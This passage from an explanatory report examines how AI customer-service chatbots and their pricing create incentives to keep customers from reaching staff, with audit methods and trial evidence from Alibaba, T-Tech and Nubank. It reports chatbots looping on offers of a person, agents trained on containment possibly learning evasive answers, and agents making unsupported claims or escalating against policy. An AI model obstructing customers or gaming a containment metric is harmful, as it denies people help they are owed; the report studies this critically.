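| Zendesk advanced messaging agents | Depends on plan | When the session ends, two hours after the first message by default, if an AI model judges the problem solved | Any escalation |
| Zendesk triage autoreplies | Depends on plan | After 72 hours, with no further check | A reply from the customer or staff |

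Zendesk said in a May 2026 press release that a separate AI model confirms every resolution it charges for. If that includes autoreplies, Zendesk no longer charges for them just because the customer didn't reply.

Vendors have practical reasons for counting a customer's silence as a resolution. Many satisfied customers presumably leave without saying so, and a vendor that charged only when customers said they were satisfied would not be paid for helping the rest. According to *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* (bosbeest, 2025), Intercom also worries that clients will cheat. A client could avoid ever paying by having its staff step in after every correct answer, before the customer could confirm it. Raje told Martin that Salesforce chose fixed rules to minimise disputes, and that it can't see why a customer closed a tab.

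Under the same rules, clients pay for failures. According to Fin's pricing page, a customer who is frustrated with the answer and leaves counts as a resolution. Sher describes a worse case, in which a customer asks for a person, the software first asks for some details, and the customer stops replying. Intercom still charges for a resolution if the client has turned on that request for details.

When Salesforce launched its Help Agent, it said it does not charge if the customer "walks away unhappy". Under the rules Raje described, it waives the charge only if the customer says they are unhappy or asks for a person. Salesforce had already agreed to buy Fin before the launch.

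Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation, but a customer who gives up on a chat may phone instead. A user of Intercom's forum raised this problem in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026).

Silence rules can make design B more profitable for the vendor. Suppose the vendor charges $0.99 on Fin's terms and everyone who gives up goes silent after an answer. It would earn $693 from the 700 contained contacts under design A and $871 from the 880 under design B, although its chatbot solved 600 problems under each. The company would still save about $1,262 after paying the higher fee. The vendor's and the company's incentives are aligned, as Sierra says, but they work against the customers who gave up. If the vendor charged only for problems that its chatbot had solved, it would earn $594 under either design. Having an AI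 model check whether problems were solved brings the bill closer to $594, though a model that reads only the conversation can't tell whether a promised refund arrived.

These terms do not prove that a vendor has kept customers from reaching staff in order to earn more fees. Clients control many of the escalation rules, and by default Fin escalates free of charge when a customer asks for a person or shows frustration.

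The incentive that the fee creates for clients is better documented. The company in bosbeest's account makes photography equipment for theme parks and museums, which lose money whenever it fails. Its staff could see Fin giving customers long lists of useless steps. If they stepped in before the customer asked for a person, Intercom counted the conversation as resolved by Fin and charged $0.99. It charged nothing if they waited until the customer had tried the steps and asked for help. During a server outage, when Fin couldn't have identified the problem, each quick reply from staff cost the company about a dollar.

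Another client in the same discussion had told staff to wait until customers clicked "talk to a human", while keeping its most valuable customers away from Fin. The fee may not have caused this delay. The client said it was training Fin and didn't think Intercom was charging for such conversations.

On 21 May 2025, Intercom announced that a reply from staff would cancel the charge. It soon withdrew the announcement, saying it had described its billing incorrectly. Under its current terms, Intercom still charges the client if Fin has answered and staff step in before the customer asks for more help.

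CallMiner recommends paying for usage instead, so that the vendor loses nothing when its agent transfers a customer. Because the client pays for every wasted minute, it has a reason to make the agent transfer customers quickly. However, a vendor that charges by the minute earns more from long, unhelpful conversations, and a few cents a minute won't deter a client that saves $8 whenever a customer gives up.

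Marketing descriptions are a poor guide to the terms, whichever model a client chooses. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* says Fin charges "only when a customer confirms" that the answer worked, which isn't true of the current terms. The commentary *Salesforce’s new prepackaged service agent gets progressive disclosure right* advises clients to get the definition of a resolution in writing.

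### What developers tell the chatbot to do

A containment target can also affect how long a chatbot keeps trying before it transfers the customer to a person. According to *Customer Service Operations*, developers use a cost-benefit analysis to decide which solutions a chatbot should attempt and how reliable each attempt needs to be. Because another attempt takes almost no computing time, an analysis that leaves out customers who give up will favour adding attempts even when they rarely work.

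CallMiner's article describes what this may look like to a customer. Its author tried to cancel a subscription with six months left, but the chatbot's records showed it ending the following month. The chatbot acknowledged that this looked wrong, then repeated the same explanation of how cancellation should work until the author demanded a transfer. The author blamed a containment target, but a chatbot whose developers had forgotten to write a rule for wrong dates would behave the same way. A customer can't tell from the conversation which explanation is right, so an auditor would need to see the chatbot's instructions.

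The vendor's contract can also affect these instructions. Intercom charges $0.99 when Fin hands a customer over as part of a "Procedure", a set of steps the client has written for a particular task, but nothing when Fin escalates under the client's general rules. Intercom explains that this pricing lets clients include a person where compliance requires one. It also means Intercom loses no revenue when a client builds in a handover. But the client pays for both Fin and staff, and it can save the $0.99 by moving the handover into its general rules or leaving it out.

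### Tuning software on logged outcomes

Companies can also use the outcomes of past conversations to adjust the software. OpenAI reports that Zendesk tests models and tunes its prompts for each use, and tracks resolution rate along with other live measures. This is evidence that outcomes inform Zendesk's design choices, but not that those choices discourage escalation.

The danger is greater if a company trains an AI agent with containment as the reward. A vague answer that made customers give up would then get the same reward as a correct one. Training could make such answers more common even if nobody told the agent to obstruct customers. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from experiments with other rewards.

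In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, developers at T-Tech trained versions of a customer-support agent on different rewards. They rewarded one version for including the verified facts that human staff had given in reply to the same request. Its responses met the customer's need 86.8% of the time, but an AI judge flagged 76.7% of its written answers for unsupported claims, distortions or broken rules. When the developers rewarded only factual accuracy, the judge flagged just 24.8% of written answers, but only 61.8% of responses met the customer's need. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, rewarding one part of the job worsened performance on another.

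T-Tech's final version used a reward that combined accuracy, coverage of the verified facts and penalties for specific mistakes, but did not include containment. The company wanted more conversations to end without staff, but only if serious errors stayed below 5% of the conversation segments that human assessors reviewed. When it compared versions on live customers, two had similar containment rates, 82.2% and 84.4%, but assessors found serious errors in 3.1% of reviewed conversations for the first and 0.9% for the second.

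In a later randomised test with about 17,500 conversations on each side, the final version raised containment from the old chatbot's 63.3% to 80.8%. The serious error rate was 0.7%. A limit on errors alone wouldn't reveal customers who had given up on reaching staff, but T-Tech also tracked repeat contacts. The share of customers who came back within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. That figure leaves out customers who gave up for good, but the fall is still good evidence that the agent was solving more problems and not just keeping people away from staff.

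## Recognising the obstacles placed between customers and staff

Design B in the earlier example raised containment by hiding the option to ask for a person. Behavioural scientists call this sludge, meaning friction that makes it harder for people to get what they want or are owed. Companies can create it on purpose or through neglect, at any point between the website and the member of staff who could solve the problem.

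### What counts as sludge

The economist Richard Thaler coined the term "sludge" as a counterpart to "nudge", the name he and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave to designs that steer people's choices without restricting them. *Nudge, not sludge* (2018) describes sludge as "nudging for evil". Thaler told Quartz that its two defining characteristics are "friction and bad intentions".

Sunstein's definition of sludge doesn't depend on intent. In *Sludge and Ordeals* (2018), he applied the word to any friction that people face when they want to go in one direction or another, and accepted that it could do good. He later narrowed it in *Sludge Audits* to "excessive or unjustified frictions", which makes sludge bad by definition, even if nobody meant any harm. He also excludes prices, so a fee for speaking to staff isn't sludge, though it may keep customers away.

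The disagreement matters because a target can produce sludge without anyone ordering it. Rohit Bhargava, a marketing writer, quotes a report about a customer-service worker named Harris. Her supervisors never told her to thwart customers, but letting them get frustrated and give up was the best way to meet her targets. Other companies may act more deliberately. The economics blog Econlife (2025) describes a journalist who found an executive willing to say that the incentives were designed to create sludge. Fortune (2024) offers a milder explanation, that many companies want cheap service and bad service is a by-product.

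Sunstein's later definition is more practical for an auditor, who can measure a delay much more easily than a motive. Intent still affects how much blame a company deserves. Sunstein considers deliberate sludge especially objectionable, though he warns that the accidental kind can also do great harm.

### When an obstacle is justified

A bank protects its customers' money by checking a caller's identity before discussing an account. Such checks also stop some honest people, so a company has to compare the fraud prevented with the valid requests blocked. Suppose an extra check on $50 refunds stops ten false claims but makes 30 honest customers give up. The company saves $2,000, but it owed $1,500 of that to the honest customers.

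Some people would keep the check anyway, because they think nobody should receive money they aren't entitled to. *Optimal Sludge?* (Sunstein and Gosset, 2020) calls this the legalist position. In its pilot survey about public benefits, the overwhelming majority of respondents would accept some payments to ineligible people to make sure eligible people got theirs, unless the number of ineligible recipients was very high. People may feel differently about a company's refunds, but the survey casts doubt on the idea that preventing fraud justifies every obstacle.

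Triage can also justify a delay. One example, from the personal-finance site HumbleDollar, is a writer who waited for a COVID-19 vaccine while nursing-home residents and health workers went first. A phone menu that puts reports of stolen cards ahead of address changes works the same way.

When staff are scarce, some customers have to wait. Business groups opposing a California bill on access to human customer service also warned that time limits would rush staff, cause mistakes and compromise data security, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026). The bill makes an exception where strict timing could increase fraud. But companies decide how many staff to hire, and a shortage that justifies a queue doesn't necessarily justify hiding the phone number.

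### How a firm can profit from hassle

Sludge can save a company money on justified complaints as well as false ones. The marketing professors Anthony Dukes and Yi Zhu modelled this in *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (2019). In their model, first-level staff can offer only limited redress, such as a small credit. To get more, a dissatisfied customer must escalate the claim to a manager, which takes time and causes frustration. Dukes and Zhu call this the hassle cost. In a simple version, a customer escalates only if

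extra redress from the manager > hassle cost of escalating

The main result is that a firm can earn more by dividing its service desk into levels, because the hassle deters people with smaller or false claims.

In an invented example, a company receives 100 genuine complaints. First-level staff can offer a $10 credit, managers refund the whole loss, and escalating costs each customer $40 in time and frustration.

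| Customers | Loss each | Extra redress from a manager | What they do | Total paid | Total if first-level staff could refund in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $30 | $20 | Accept the credit | $500 | $1,500 |
| 30 | $60 | $50 | Escalate | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| 20 | $150 | $140 | Escalate | $3,000 | $3,000 |

The firm saves $1,000 in refunds, which its customers lose, and those who escalate bear another $2,000 in hassle. If the hassle cost rose to $60, the customers who had lost $60 would also give up, and the firm would save $2,500.

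If the hassle cost fell below $20, everyone would escalate and the firm would save nothing. *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management* (Dukes, 2016), an early account of the model, likewise found that the arrangement pays only if customers' hassle costs are high enough. It also found that firms give first-level staff more authority when the product is more expensive.

In *Why Bad Customer Service Is Probably Here to Stay* (2019), Dukes and Zhu argue that firms are more likely to use this strategy in markets with little competition, citing airlines, cable companies and internet providers. Firms that rely on customers staying for years have less to gain from it. According to a University of Minnesota summary, these firms use fewer levels and offer more redress, but probably raise their prices to pay for it. In the example, the firm saves an average of $10 per complaint,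 so it loses money overall if its treatment of these customers costs it more than $10 each in future profit.

Containment saves staff time, whereas making refunds a hassle to claim reduces how much a company pays out. Dukes and Zhu wrote in *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019) that some companies may profit from such hassles even when removing them would add no operating costs. Cheaper AI agents therefore won't necessarily make refunds easier to get.

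The evidence for the model is suggestive. Dukes and Zhu studied incentives at more than a dozen companies and interviewed call-centre managers. One call centre in India, which served a seller of language-learning products, barred first-level staff from giving refunds. Staff told customers who insisted on a refund to phone the US headquarters during business hours. This example shows that such arrangements exist, but not how much they save. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *'Your call is important to us'* (2020) reports that the researchers relied on anecdotes and published reports and did not themselves measure customer service across industries.

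The closest experimental evidence concerns mail-in rebates. Sunstein describes a study by Tasoff and Letzler (2014) in which people thought they had about an 80% chance of claiming a rebate within 30 days, but only 31% did. Reminders made no difference. When the researchers dropped the requirement to print and sign a page, the share rose to about 54%. This supports the idea that a small hassle can deter many valid claims, and suggests that customers weigh the hassle less accurately than they do in the simple model. Participants didn't have to argue with a service desk, though, so the study doesn't directly test the effect of dividing one into levels.

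### The obstacles in the order customers meet them

Most obstacles in phone menus have a counterpart in chatbots.

| Obstacle | On the phone | In a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden number | The number is hard to find or works only at awkward hours | The chatbot gives a general help link instead of a connection |
| Compulsory menu | Every caller must go through the prompts | Every customer must try the chatbot first |
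| Requests to rephrase | The system keeps asking the caller to say it again | The chatbot repeats its answer or asks for the same details |
| Ignored request | Pressing zero leads back to the menu | Typing "representative" brings another automated reply |
| Broken offer of a person | The promised person turns out to be a voicemail greeting | The chatbot offers a person but never connects one |
| Disconnection | The line drops while the caller is on hold | The session ends before anyone joins |
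| Unanswered ticket | Nobody returns the message | Nobody replies to the case the chatbot opened |

HumbleDollar recounts that Thaler, who lives in Chicago, considered a £1 trial subscription to a London newspaper but didn't take it. The subscription would have renewed at £27 a month, and to cancel he would have had to phone London during London business hours, on a line that wasn't toll-free. A chatbot that tells customers to find help elsewhere also leaves them to make contact themselves. *SCOPE* (2026), which presents a method for checking AI agents against written policies, doesn't count a phone number, an email address or a general support link as an escalation.

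A **compulsory menu** makes customers go through automated prompts before they can reach a person. In *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, the consumer advocate Christopher Elliott published the account of a reader, Gerri Hether, who spends five to ten minutes on prompts and gets voicemail nine times out of ten. Chatbots can serve the same role as first-level staff. According to Fortune, an automated first tier is cheaper, and many customers give up before they reach someone who can give a refund.

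**Requests to rephrase.** Zhu told the Minnesota Star Tribune that callers have to say certain keywords to get what they want. In the subscription case described earlier, a chatbot kept giving a CallMiner writer the same explanation for a wrong date. Staff can also make customers repeat themselves. When a columnist for the trade publication CCW Digital complained to a package service, most of the replies only asked him to restate what he had already written.

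**Ignored request.** Sue Le Grand, another of Elliott's readers, usually gets through by typing "representative" several times, but customers who ask only once may not. Zhu said some phone systems respond to anger instead of the request, transferring callers only "when you are about to explode". Staff may be less able to help by then. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* found that staff at Alibaba could do much less to restore service quality when an algorithm brought them in after detecting frustration or scepticism. Staff who stepped in earlier on their own initiative did better, although they may have chosen easier cases.

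**Unfulfilled offer of a person.** After hackers emptied Amy Pollick's PayPal account, she asked the company's automated assistant for help. It replied that it couldn't process her request and offered to connect her to a person. She typed "Yes" four times, and each time it repeated the offer word for word. Nobody joined the chat. She had also written to PayPal's executive office and heard nothing. She spent two weeks trying to recover $125 and got it back only when Elliott contacted the company.

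The assistant had told Pollick that it was still in beta testing, so the loop may have been a software fault. It is sludge under Sunstein's definition either way. A "dead-end hotline" for cancelling products and services, which cost Toyota's finance arm $60 million according to Econlife, may be an older phone version of the loop.

**Disconnection.** The largest case concerns Direct Express, a prepaid card that Comerica Bank ran for people receiving US federal benefits. In a lawsuit, the CFPB (2024), the US consumer-finance regulator, alleged that since April 2019 the bank's vendors had intentionally cut off almost 25 million calls from customers on hold, or about seven for each of the 3.4 million cardholders. Comerica had sued the regulator the month before, calling its investigation unlawful, according to American Banker's *CFPB sues Comerica over abuses of federal benefits users*. A chat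 session that times out can also cut a customer off, and it may count as a resolution under the Copilot Studio rules described earlier.

**Unanswered ticket.** The same lawsuit alleged that Comerica had failed more than 20,000 times to address fraud complaints on time, Payments Dive reports. *SCOPE* counts a reply as an escalation if it opens a ticket for a human specialist or tells the customer that someone will be in touch. That is a reasonable way to classify the reply, but it doesn't show whether anyone looked at the ticket, so an auditor has to wait to find out.

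### What language models change

Older systems could plausibly miss a request for a person. Language models can recognise one in many different wordings, so companies have a weaker excuse for ignoring it. But recognising that a customer needs a person doesn't guarantee a transfer. PayPal's assistant, which introduced itself as generative AI, offered to connect the customer to a person but failed to do so.

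Language models can also generate more persuasive reasons to stay with the automated service. A recorded menu plays the same message to everyone, whereas a language model's replies can suggest one more fix, mention the long queue or include a question that sounds essential. The cases above involve only repetition, so persuasion is a risk to test for rather than an established practice. Persuasion could be hard to spot because each reply might look helpful on its own. Auditors can count the replies between a customer's first request for a person and the transfer.

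Developers also have to decide when a transfer is a mistake. In an airline simulation in *XYEval* (2026), a customer demanded compensation for a flight that had already taken place, then asked for a supervisor. The AI agent transferred the customer, which the paper describes as a surrender and unhelpful. The airline's policy ruled out a refund, so a supervisor may have had nothing to add, but the customer had explicitly asked for one. A developer who trained an agent to avoid such "surrenders" could teach it to ignore requests for staff.

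*SCOPE* has a similar difficulty. It scores an agent as correct if the agent escalates exactly when the case warrants it, so the company must decide whether a customer's request for a person is reason enough to escalate.

### A sludge audit of one journey

Sunstein proposes that companies and public bodies regularly audit their sludge. They should look for burdens that have outlived their purpose, choose the least burdensome way to achieve each goal, and check that the benefits justify the costs. In customer service, an auditor can start with one common problem, such as a charge the customer doesn't recognise.

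Testers act as customers and use no inside knowledge. They start a clock when they open the company's website and stop it when someone with the authority to settle the problem responds. Each click, menu choice or answer counts as a step. A dead end is any point where the tester can't continue without starting again.

| Stage | Steps | Minutes | Reason for the friction | Minutes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
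| Find the phone number | 5 | 4 | None | 1 |
| Go through the menu | 4 | 3 | Triage | 1 |
| Prove identity | 2 | 2 | Fraud check | 2 |
| Explain the problem, then rephrase it twice | 3 | 3 | Routing, which needs one explanation | 1 |
| Ask for a person three times | 3 | 3 | None after the first request | 1 |
| Wait in the queue | 1 | 12 | Scarce staff | 12 |
| Repeat everything to the member of staff | 2 | 3 | None if the transfer is warm | 0 |
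| **Total** | **20** | **30** | | **18** |

At least 12 of the 30 minutes are sludge. The auditor should also ask whether the company could shorten the queue at a reasonable cost.

Dead ends add more time. Suppose one call in four drops at the end of the queue, after 27 minutes, and the customer always starts again. Customers then average 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or one-third, of a dropped call before a successful one, so the average journey takes 30 + (27 ÷ 3) = 39 minutes. Removing the dead ends and the unnecessary friction would save 21 minutes per customer. For 10,000 customers a year, that is 3,500 hours, worth $94,500 at the $27 an hour Sunstein uses.

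Units are easy to get wrong in such sums. Sunstein estimates that a faster airport-security programme saves five million people 20 minutes on each of four trips a year, and he gives the total as 400 million hours, but it is 400 million minutes, or about 6.7 million hours. At $27 an hour, the saving is $180 million, not the "at least US$1 billion" he gives.

An average time can also fall because more customers give up. A customer who gives up after five minutes has a shorter journey than one who gets help after 39, so the auditor should report the share of customers who reach a member of staff alongside the average time. Testers told to persist can find the dead ends, but counting the real customers who gave up there requires the company's logs.

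The company may not want to act on the audit's results. Sunstein concedes that an audit gives a firm no incentive to remove sludge that benefits it, and the $94,500 in this example is the value of the customers' time, not the company's. Mills (2024), in *Deceptive choice architecture and behavioral audits*, proposes audits as a tool for regulating such designs.

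## Deciding when the system should hand over

Even a company that wants customers to reach staff has to decide when its software should hand over a conversation. If it does so after one message, staff spend time on requests the software could have handled, but if it waits for ten, they may be too late to fix the problem.

### The triggers a designer can choose

Designers can choose from six common triggers, and most systems combine several of them.

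| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks for a person | Customers who know they need one | Customers who don't know they can ask, or who believe a wrong answer |
| The software has low confidence | Problems the customer hasn't noticed yet | Confident mistakes |
| Several attempts have failed | Loops and repeated misunderstandings | Wrong answers that nobody disputes |
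| The customer sounds frustrated | Service that is going badly for any reason | Customers who stay polite or leave quietly |
| The type of issue | Cases that the company knows will need a person | Issues that change during the conversation |
| The amount at stake | Rare, expensive mistakes | Small sums that matter a lot to the customer |

A language model's own confidence is a weak guide to whether it is right. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative used at T-Tech, where a second model, called a critic, was trained on records of staff accepting or rejecting the software's suggestions. The software takes an important step only if the critic's score is above a threshold. The company sets this threshold so that staff would accept, say, 90% of the steps that pass, and can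 set a higher one for steps with more serious consequences.

The critic's precision was 3.84 points higher than that of a method based on the model's own confidence. In a trial with about 15,000 customers in each group, the system completed 45% of sessions without staff and cut staff time per customer by 39%, with no significant change in resolution quality. But the 45% includes sessions where the customer stopped replying. The critic's training data was also noisy, because 37.2% of rejections came from staff preferences or optional steps.

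Low-confidence handovers can also show a company what to fix. Under the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for people and AI agents working together, an agent that declines to act records a reason, such as insufficient evidence or conflicting policies. Many such records may point to missing tools or unclear rules, but a containment target counts all of these handovers as failures.

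T-Tech's newer support agent, described in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, hands over when a request needs powers it doesn't have, when the customer explicitly asks for a person, or when a dispute remains unresolved. It doesn't hand over a question just because it's hard, if it can answer from its sources. This rule depends on the agent correctly identifying what its sources support. On 500 requests that an older chatbot had passed to staff, the AI judge described earlier still flagged 8.6% of the agent's written answers.

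Software can also hand over too readily. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tested 20 AI models on simulated customers with different personalities. When the customer kept talking after the agent had made its decision, 31.2% of conversations (179) ended in a handover, compared with 3.8% for a neutral customer. The graders marked 152 of those 179 handovers as wrong. In one case, three models answered the customer's question and closed the case, as the company's policy required, while the other 17 passed it to a manager.

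When a system hands over to staff depends partly on what the company measures. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) report on five AI agents at the bank Nubank. They note that sending hard cases and frustrated customers straight to staff typically raises satisfaction but lowers the self-service rate, Nubank's measure of automation. A team judged only on that rate has a reason to set the system to hand over fewer of both.

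### The Alibaba experiment

The most detailed evidence on handovers comes from Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. From 15 to 31 August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 302 customer-service workers to supervise an AI agent and 345 to continue without one. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* analyses 680,676 of these workers' chats.

The AI agent took on only standard requests, which made up 5.8% of the chats. Supervisors handled all their other chats themselves and could take over from the AI agent at any time. Two algorithms also monitored its conversations, one for signs of frustration and the other for requests that had moved beyond what the agent could do.

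For standard requests, chats were 16.8% shorter in the group with the AI agent, and ratings were 0.412 points lower on a five-point scale. Repeat contacts within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points. This rise wasn't statistically significant, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about half a point to a rise of about five, so the result doesn't rule out a real increase. When the researchers analysed the data by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant.

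The supervisors' other chats improved slightly. They were 1.8% shorter and rated 0.091 points higher, apparently because the supervisors had fewer standard requests to answer and switched away from these chats less often. Across all chats, neither ratings nor repeat contacts changed significantly.

### Results by type of handover

The researchers then matched each of 11,069 chats that the AI agent had started to a similar chat that a person had handled from the beginning. The changes below are relative to those matched chats.

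| What happened | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm detected a request beyond the AI agent's ability | 44.1% | +21% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Algorithm detected frustration | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Supervisor took over first | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (borderline) | −0.524 |
| No handover | 35.0% | −48% | No significant change | −0.858 |

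(The paper gives the changes in duration as 19.1%, 40.8%, 9.5% and −64.6%. Those are changes in the logarithm of duration, which are close to percentages only when they are small, so the table converts them. The 16.8% above would become 15.5%.)

When a request was beyond the AI agent's ability, staff could still provide service as good as if they had handled the whole chat, although it took longer. They did much worse when they stepped in after the algorithm had detected frustration than when they stepped in sooner on their own initiative.

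Sorting requests by type wasn't enough to decide when to hand over. Alibaba had classified all these requests as suitable for the AI agent, yet the agent finished only 35% of them alone. Those chats would count as successes in a containment rate, but customers rated them almost as badly as the chats in which they became frustrated.

Alibaba randomised which workers had the AI agent, but not how each chat ended, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the overall results. The researchers matched chats on twelve characteristics, including the type of issue, the worker's past performance and the tone of the customer's first message, but frustration develops later. The frustrated group contains only chats that went badly, whereas the matched chats include some that started the same way and went well. Some of the frustrated customers would have become angry with a person too, so the figures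 of 6 points and 0.928 probably overstate the harm done by the AI agent and the late handover.

The advantage of early takeovers is clearer for repeat contacts than for ratings. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that chance could explain the 0.4-point gap in ratings between supervisors' own takeovers and those triggered by frustration, but probably not the 9-point gap in repeat contacts. However, supervisors may have picked chats that were easier to resolve.

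### Why late handovers go badly

After a handover triggered by frustration, workers sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical one. They also asked fewer useful questions, offered less specific solutions and took the initiative less often. They showed about as much empathy as in other handovers.

The researchers link this to learned helplessness, the theory that people stop trying when they believe their actions make no difference. By the time the algorithm detected a customer's anger, the conversation had often gone on for a while without progress, so workers may have concluded that they couldn't save it. Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, gives the same explanation in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*.

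That account is plausible, but the study inferred the workers' motives from chat records. Workers who join late may ask fewer questions because the customer has already answered them. Pay may also matter, since workers earned the same for a standard request whether they or the AI agent finished it. The paper mentions a quality bonus only for their other chats. If standard requests earned no such bonus, workers had little financial reason to spend longer on an angry customer.

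The experiment suggests what would happen if a chatbot delayed handovers to protect its containment rate, though it didn't test this directly. Suppose developers add three more attempts before each transfer. Some customers get their answer and others give up, and both groups raise containment. The rest reach staff later and angrier, when staff can do less for them or may not try as hard. The containment rate doesn't show this damage because it counts late and early transfers the same. The break-even rule described earlier would also make the extra attempts look better than they are, because it assumes staff are just as effective after the chatbot has failed.

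Companies can bring staff in earlier by making the frustration algorithm more sensitive, but this produces more false alarms. They could also assign some workers only to supervise AI agents. Those workers might spot trouble sooner, but they would spend their days with angry customers and could become less familiar with ordinary cases. Alibaba might also lose the improvement in its supervisors' other chats. Lu recommends extra training, incentives and recognition for anyone in that role.

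### What newer trials add

Alibaba's AI agent dates from 2024, and newer agents do better. In T-Tech's 2026 trial, the new agent raised containment and reduced repeat contacts. Average satisfaction was slightly lower (4.38 compared with 4.45), but the difference wasn't significant. However, the trial compared the agent with an older chatbot, not with people.

Customers asked for a person in 11.8% of conversations with the old chatbot and 11.7% with the new agent. If every request led to a transfer, requests accounted for about a third of the old chatbot's handovers and about 60% of the new agent's. As software gets better at solving problems, fewer handovers happen for other reasons, so a company that wants still higher containment may be more tempted to resist customers who ask for a person.

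At Nubank, Gupta and colleagues compared how willing customers were to recommend the bank after contact with an AI agent or with expert staff. The AI agent's score was within about ten points of the staff's in four of the five areas, but the gap was larger in debt management. Staff presumably receive many of the cases that the AI agent can't finish, so this comparison may make the agent look better than it is.

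Neither trial randomised when handover happened. A company could do this by randomly assigning half its customers to be transferred after one failed attempt and half after three, then comparing repeat contacts and satisfaction across everyone in each group, including those who gave up. This would avoid the main weakness of the Alibaba comparisons, because neither group would consist only of chats that had gone badly.

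### Why customers avoid a chatbot that may transfer them

The prospect of a handover also discourages customers from using the chatbot at all, an effect known as gatekeeper aversion that Kagan and colleagues found. Their first experiment separated its causes by having 597 people each make 33 choices between queueing for a person and starting with a chatbot, with varying waits and chances of success.

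In one version, without the labels or the uncertainty, people chose between a single wait followed by service and a journey that always had two stages of service. People who only wanted to save time would have chosen the two-stage journey in 5.5 of every 11 decisions, but participants chose it in about 4.4. They chose it even less often when they didn't know whether they would need the second stage. Telling them the first stage was a chatbot reduced its use further, but only when waits were longer.

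People didn't seem to dislike chatbots as such. When 100 people chose between a chatbot and a person who were equally likely to fail and transfer them, 51 picked the chatbot.

The researchers also measured the remedies mentioned earlier, two by experiment and one by modelling:

- **Showing the average total wait** raised use of the chatbot by up to 20 percentage points when waits were long, but had no significant effect when they were short.
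- **Admitting when the chatbot can't help** made people more willing to use it than a chatbot that always suggested a solution, right or wrong. This worked only when waits were short.
- **Moving customers up the queue after the chatbot fails** reduced staffing costs by 11.5% to 14.7% in a simulation where their wait was 10% shorter than other customers'. Combining all three remedies saved up to 19.7%.

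The "long" stages averaged only 40 seconds and participants had no real problem to solve, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to a disputed bill. *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, the journal version of the study, warns that companies that ignore customers' reluctance to use chatbots may choose the wrong levels of technology and staffing and face higher costs as a result.

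A chatbot that keeps offering answers to avoid a transfer may put customers off, as the one that always suggested a solution did.

### Passing on the context

Most customers prefer warm transfers, as mentioned earlier. *Customer Service Operations* says chatbots typically can't provide them, but that is less true of current products. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce pass on the conversation history, and Fin can add a summary. The paper points out that none of these features shows whether the person who receives the context understands it.

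*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out what an AI agent should pass on:

- the original request, word for word
- what the agent has done, what failed and how things stand now
- why it is handing over, with the evidence
- enough detail for work to resume from the same point
- a suggested next step, clearly labelled as a suggestion

For a missing parcel, the note might record that the customer wants a refund, the courier has confirmed the loss, and the amount is above the agent's limit. The member of staff could then approve the refund without asking the customer anything.

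Good notes don't make up for a late handover. Alibaba's supervisors were assigned to each chat from the start and could follow it on screen, so they had more context than most staff who receive a transfer. Customers who had already become frustrated still gave much lower ratings and contacted support again more often.

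## Checking whether requests for a person are being suppressed

A customer who types "representative" and gets another automated reply still counts as contained if they then leave. An auditor with access to the company's logs can find out how often this happens. Each of the six checks below can raise a false alarm, and a company can game any of them, so the auditor should see whether several give the same result.

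| Check | What suppression looks like | Innocent explanation | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find every request for a person | Customers ask again and again | An outage made more people need staff | Hide the option, so that few people ask |
| Measure the share honoured and the time taken | Few requests succeed, even when staff are free | Customers asked outside staffed hours | Count an offer or an unanswered ticket as a person |
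| Link repeat contacts across channels | Contained customers soon phone about the same problem | They had a follow-up question | Count one channel only, or make the others hard to reach |
| Judge a random sample of contained conversations | Many problems remain unsolved | The chatbot is weak, but staff were easy to reach | Choose which conversations the auditor sees |
| Survey customers who left | Many wanted a person and couldn't get one | Unhappy customers answer more often | Survey only those who finished the conversation |
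| Offer a random group a person at once | The group gets more problems solved | Staff are better at problems the other customers never wanted to take to them | Understaff the line for that group |

The auditor should start from raw records, because company dashboards already apply the company's counting rules. The records should show every message and key press with its time, every transfer, when a member of staff joined, and why each contact closed. Comparing the logs with phone bills or vendor invoices can reveal contacts missing from the logs. Record-keeping rules like those New York City has proposed would also help.

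Gaps within a conversation can also cause labeling errors. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, a language model's labels for chats matched human labels more than 85% of the time, but missing screenshots and staff replies caused systematic errors. In one chat, the model gave a worker no credit for initiative because the log lacked the worker's last reply.

### Finding the requests

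Some requests for a person are explicit, such as pressing zero, typing "agent" or saying yes when the chatbot offers one. Others are implied, such as asking for a phone number, writing "you're not helping" or repeating the same problem three times. *Detecting Egregious Conversations between Customers and Virtual Agents* (2017) used similar signs to find bad chatbot conversations, including a request for a person followed by the chatbot's reply that it wasn't trained to help.

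A search for keywords will miss unusual wordings, so the auditor should also read a random sample of conversations in which the search found nothing. If 300 of these contain no request, the true share is probably below 1%. (When a sample of *n* contains no cases, 3 ÷ *n* is a good approximation of the upper limit at 95% confidence.)

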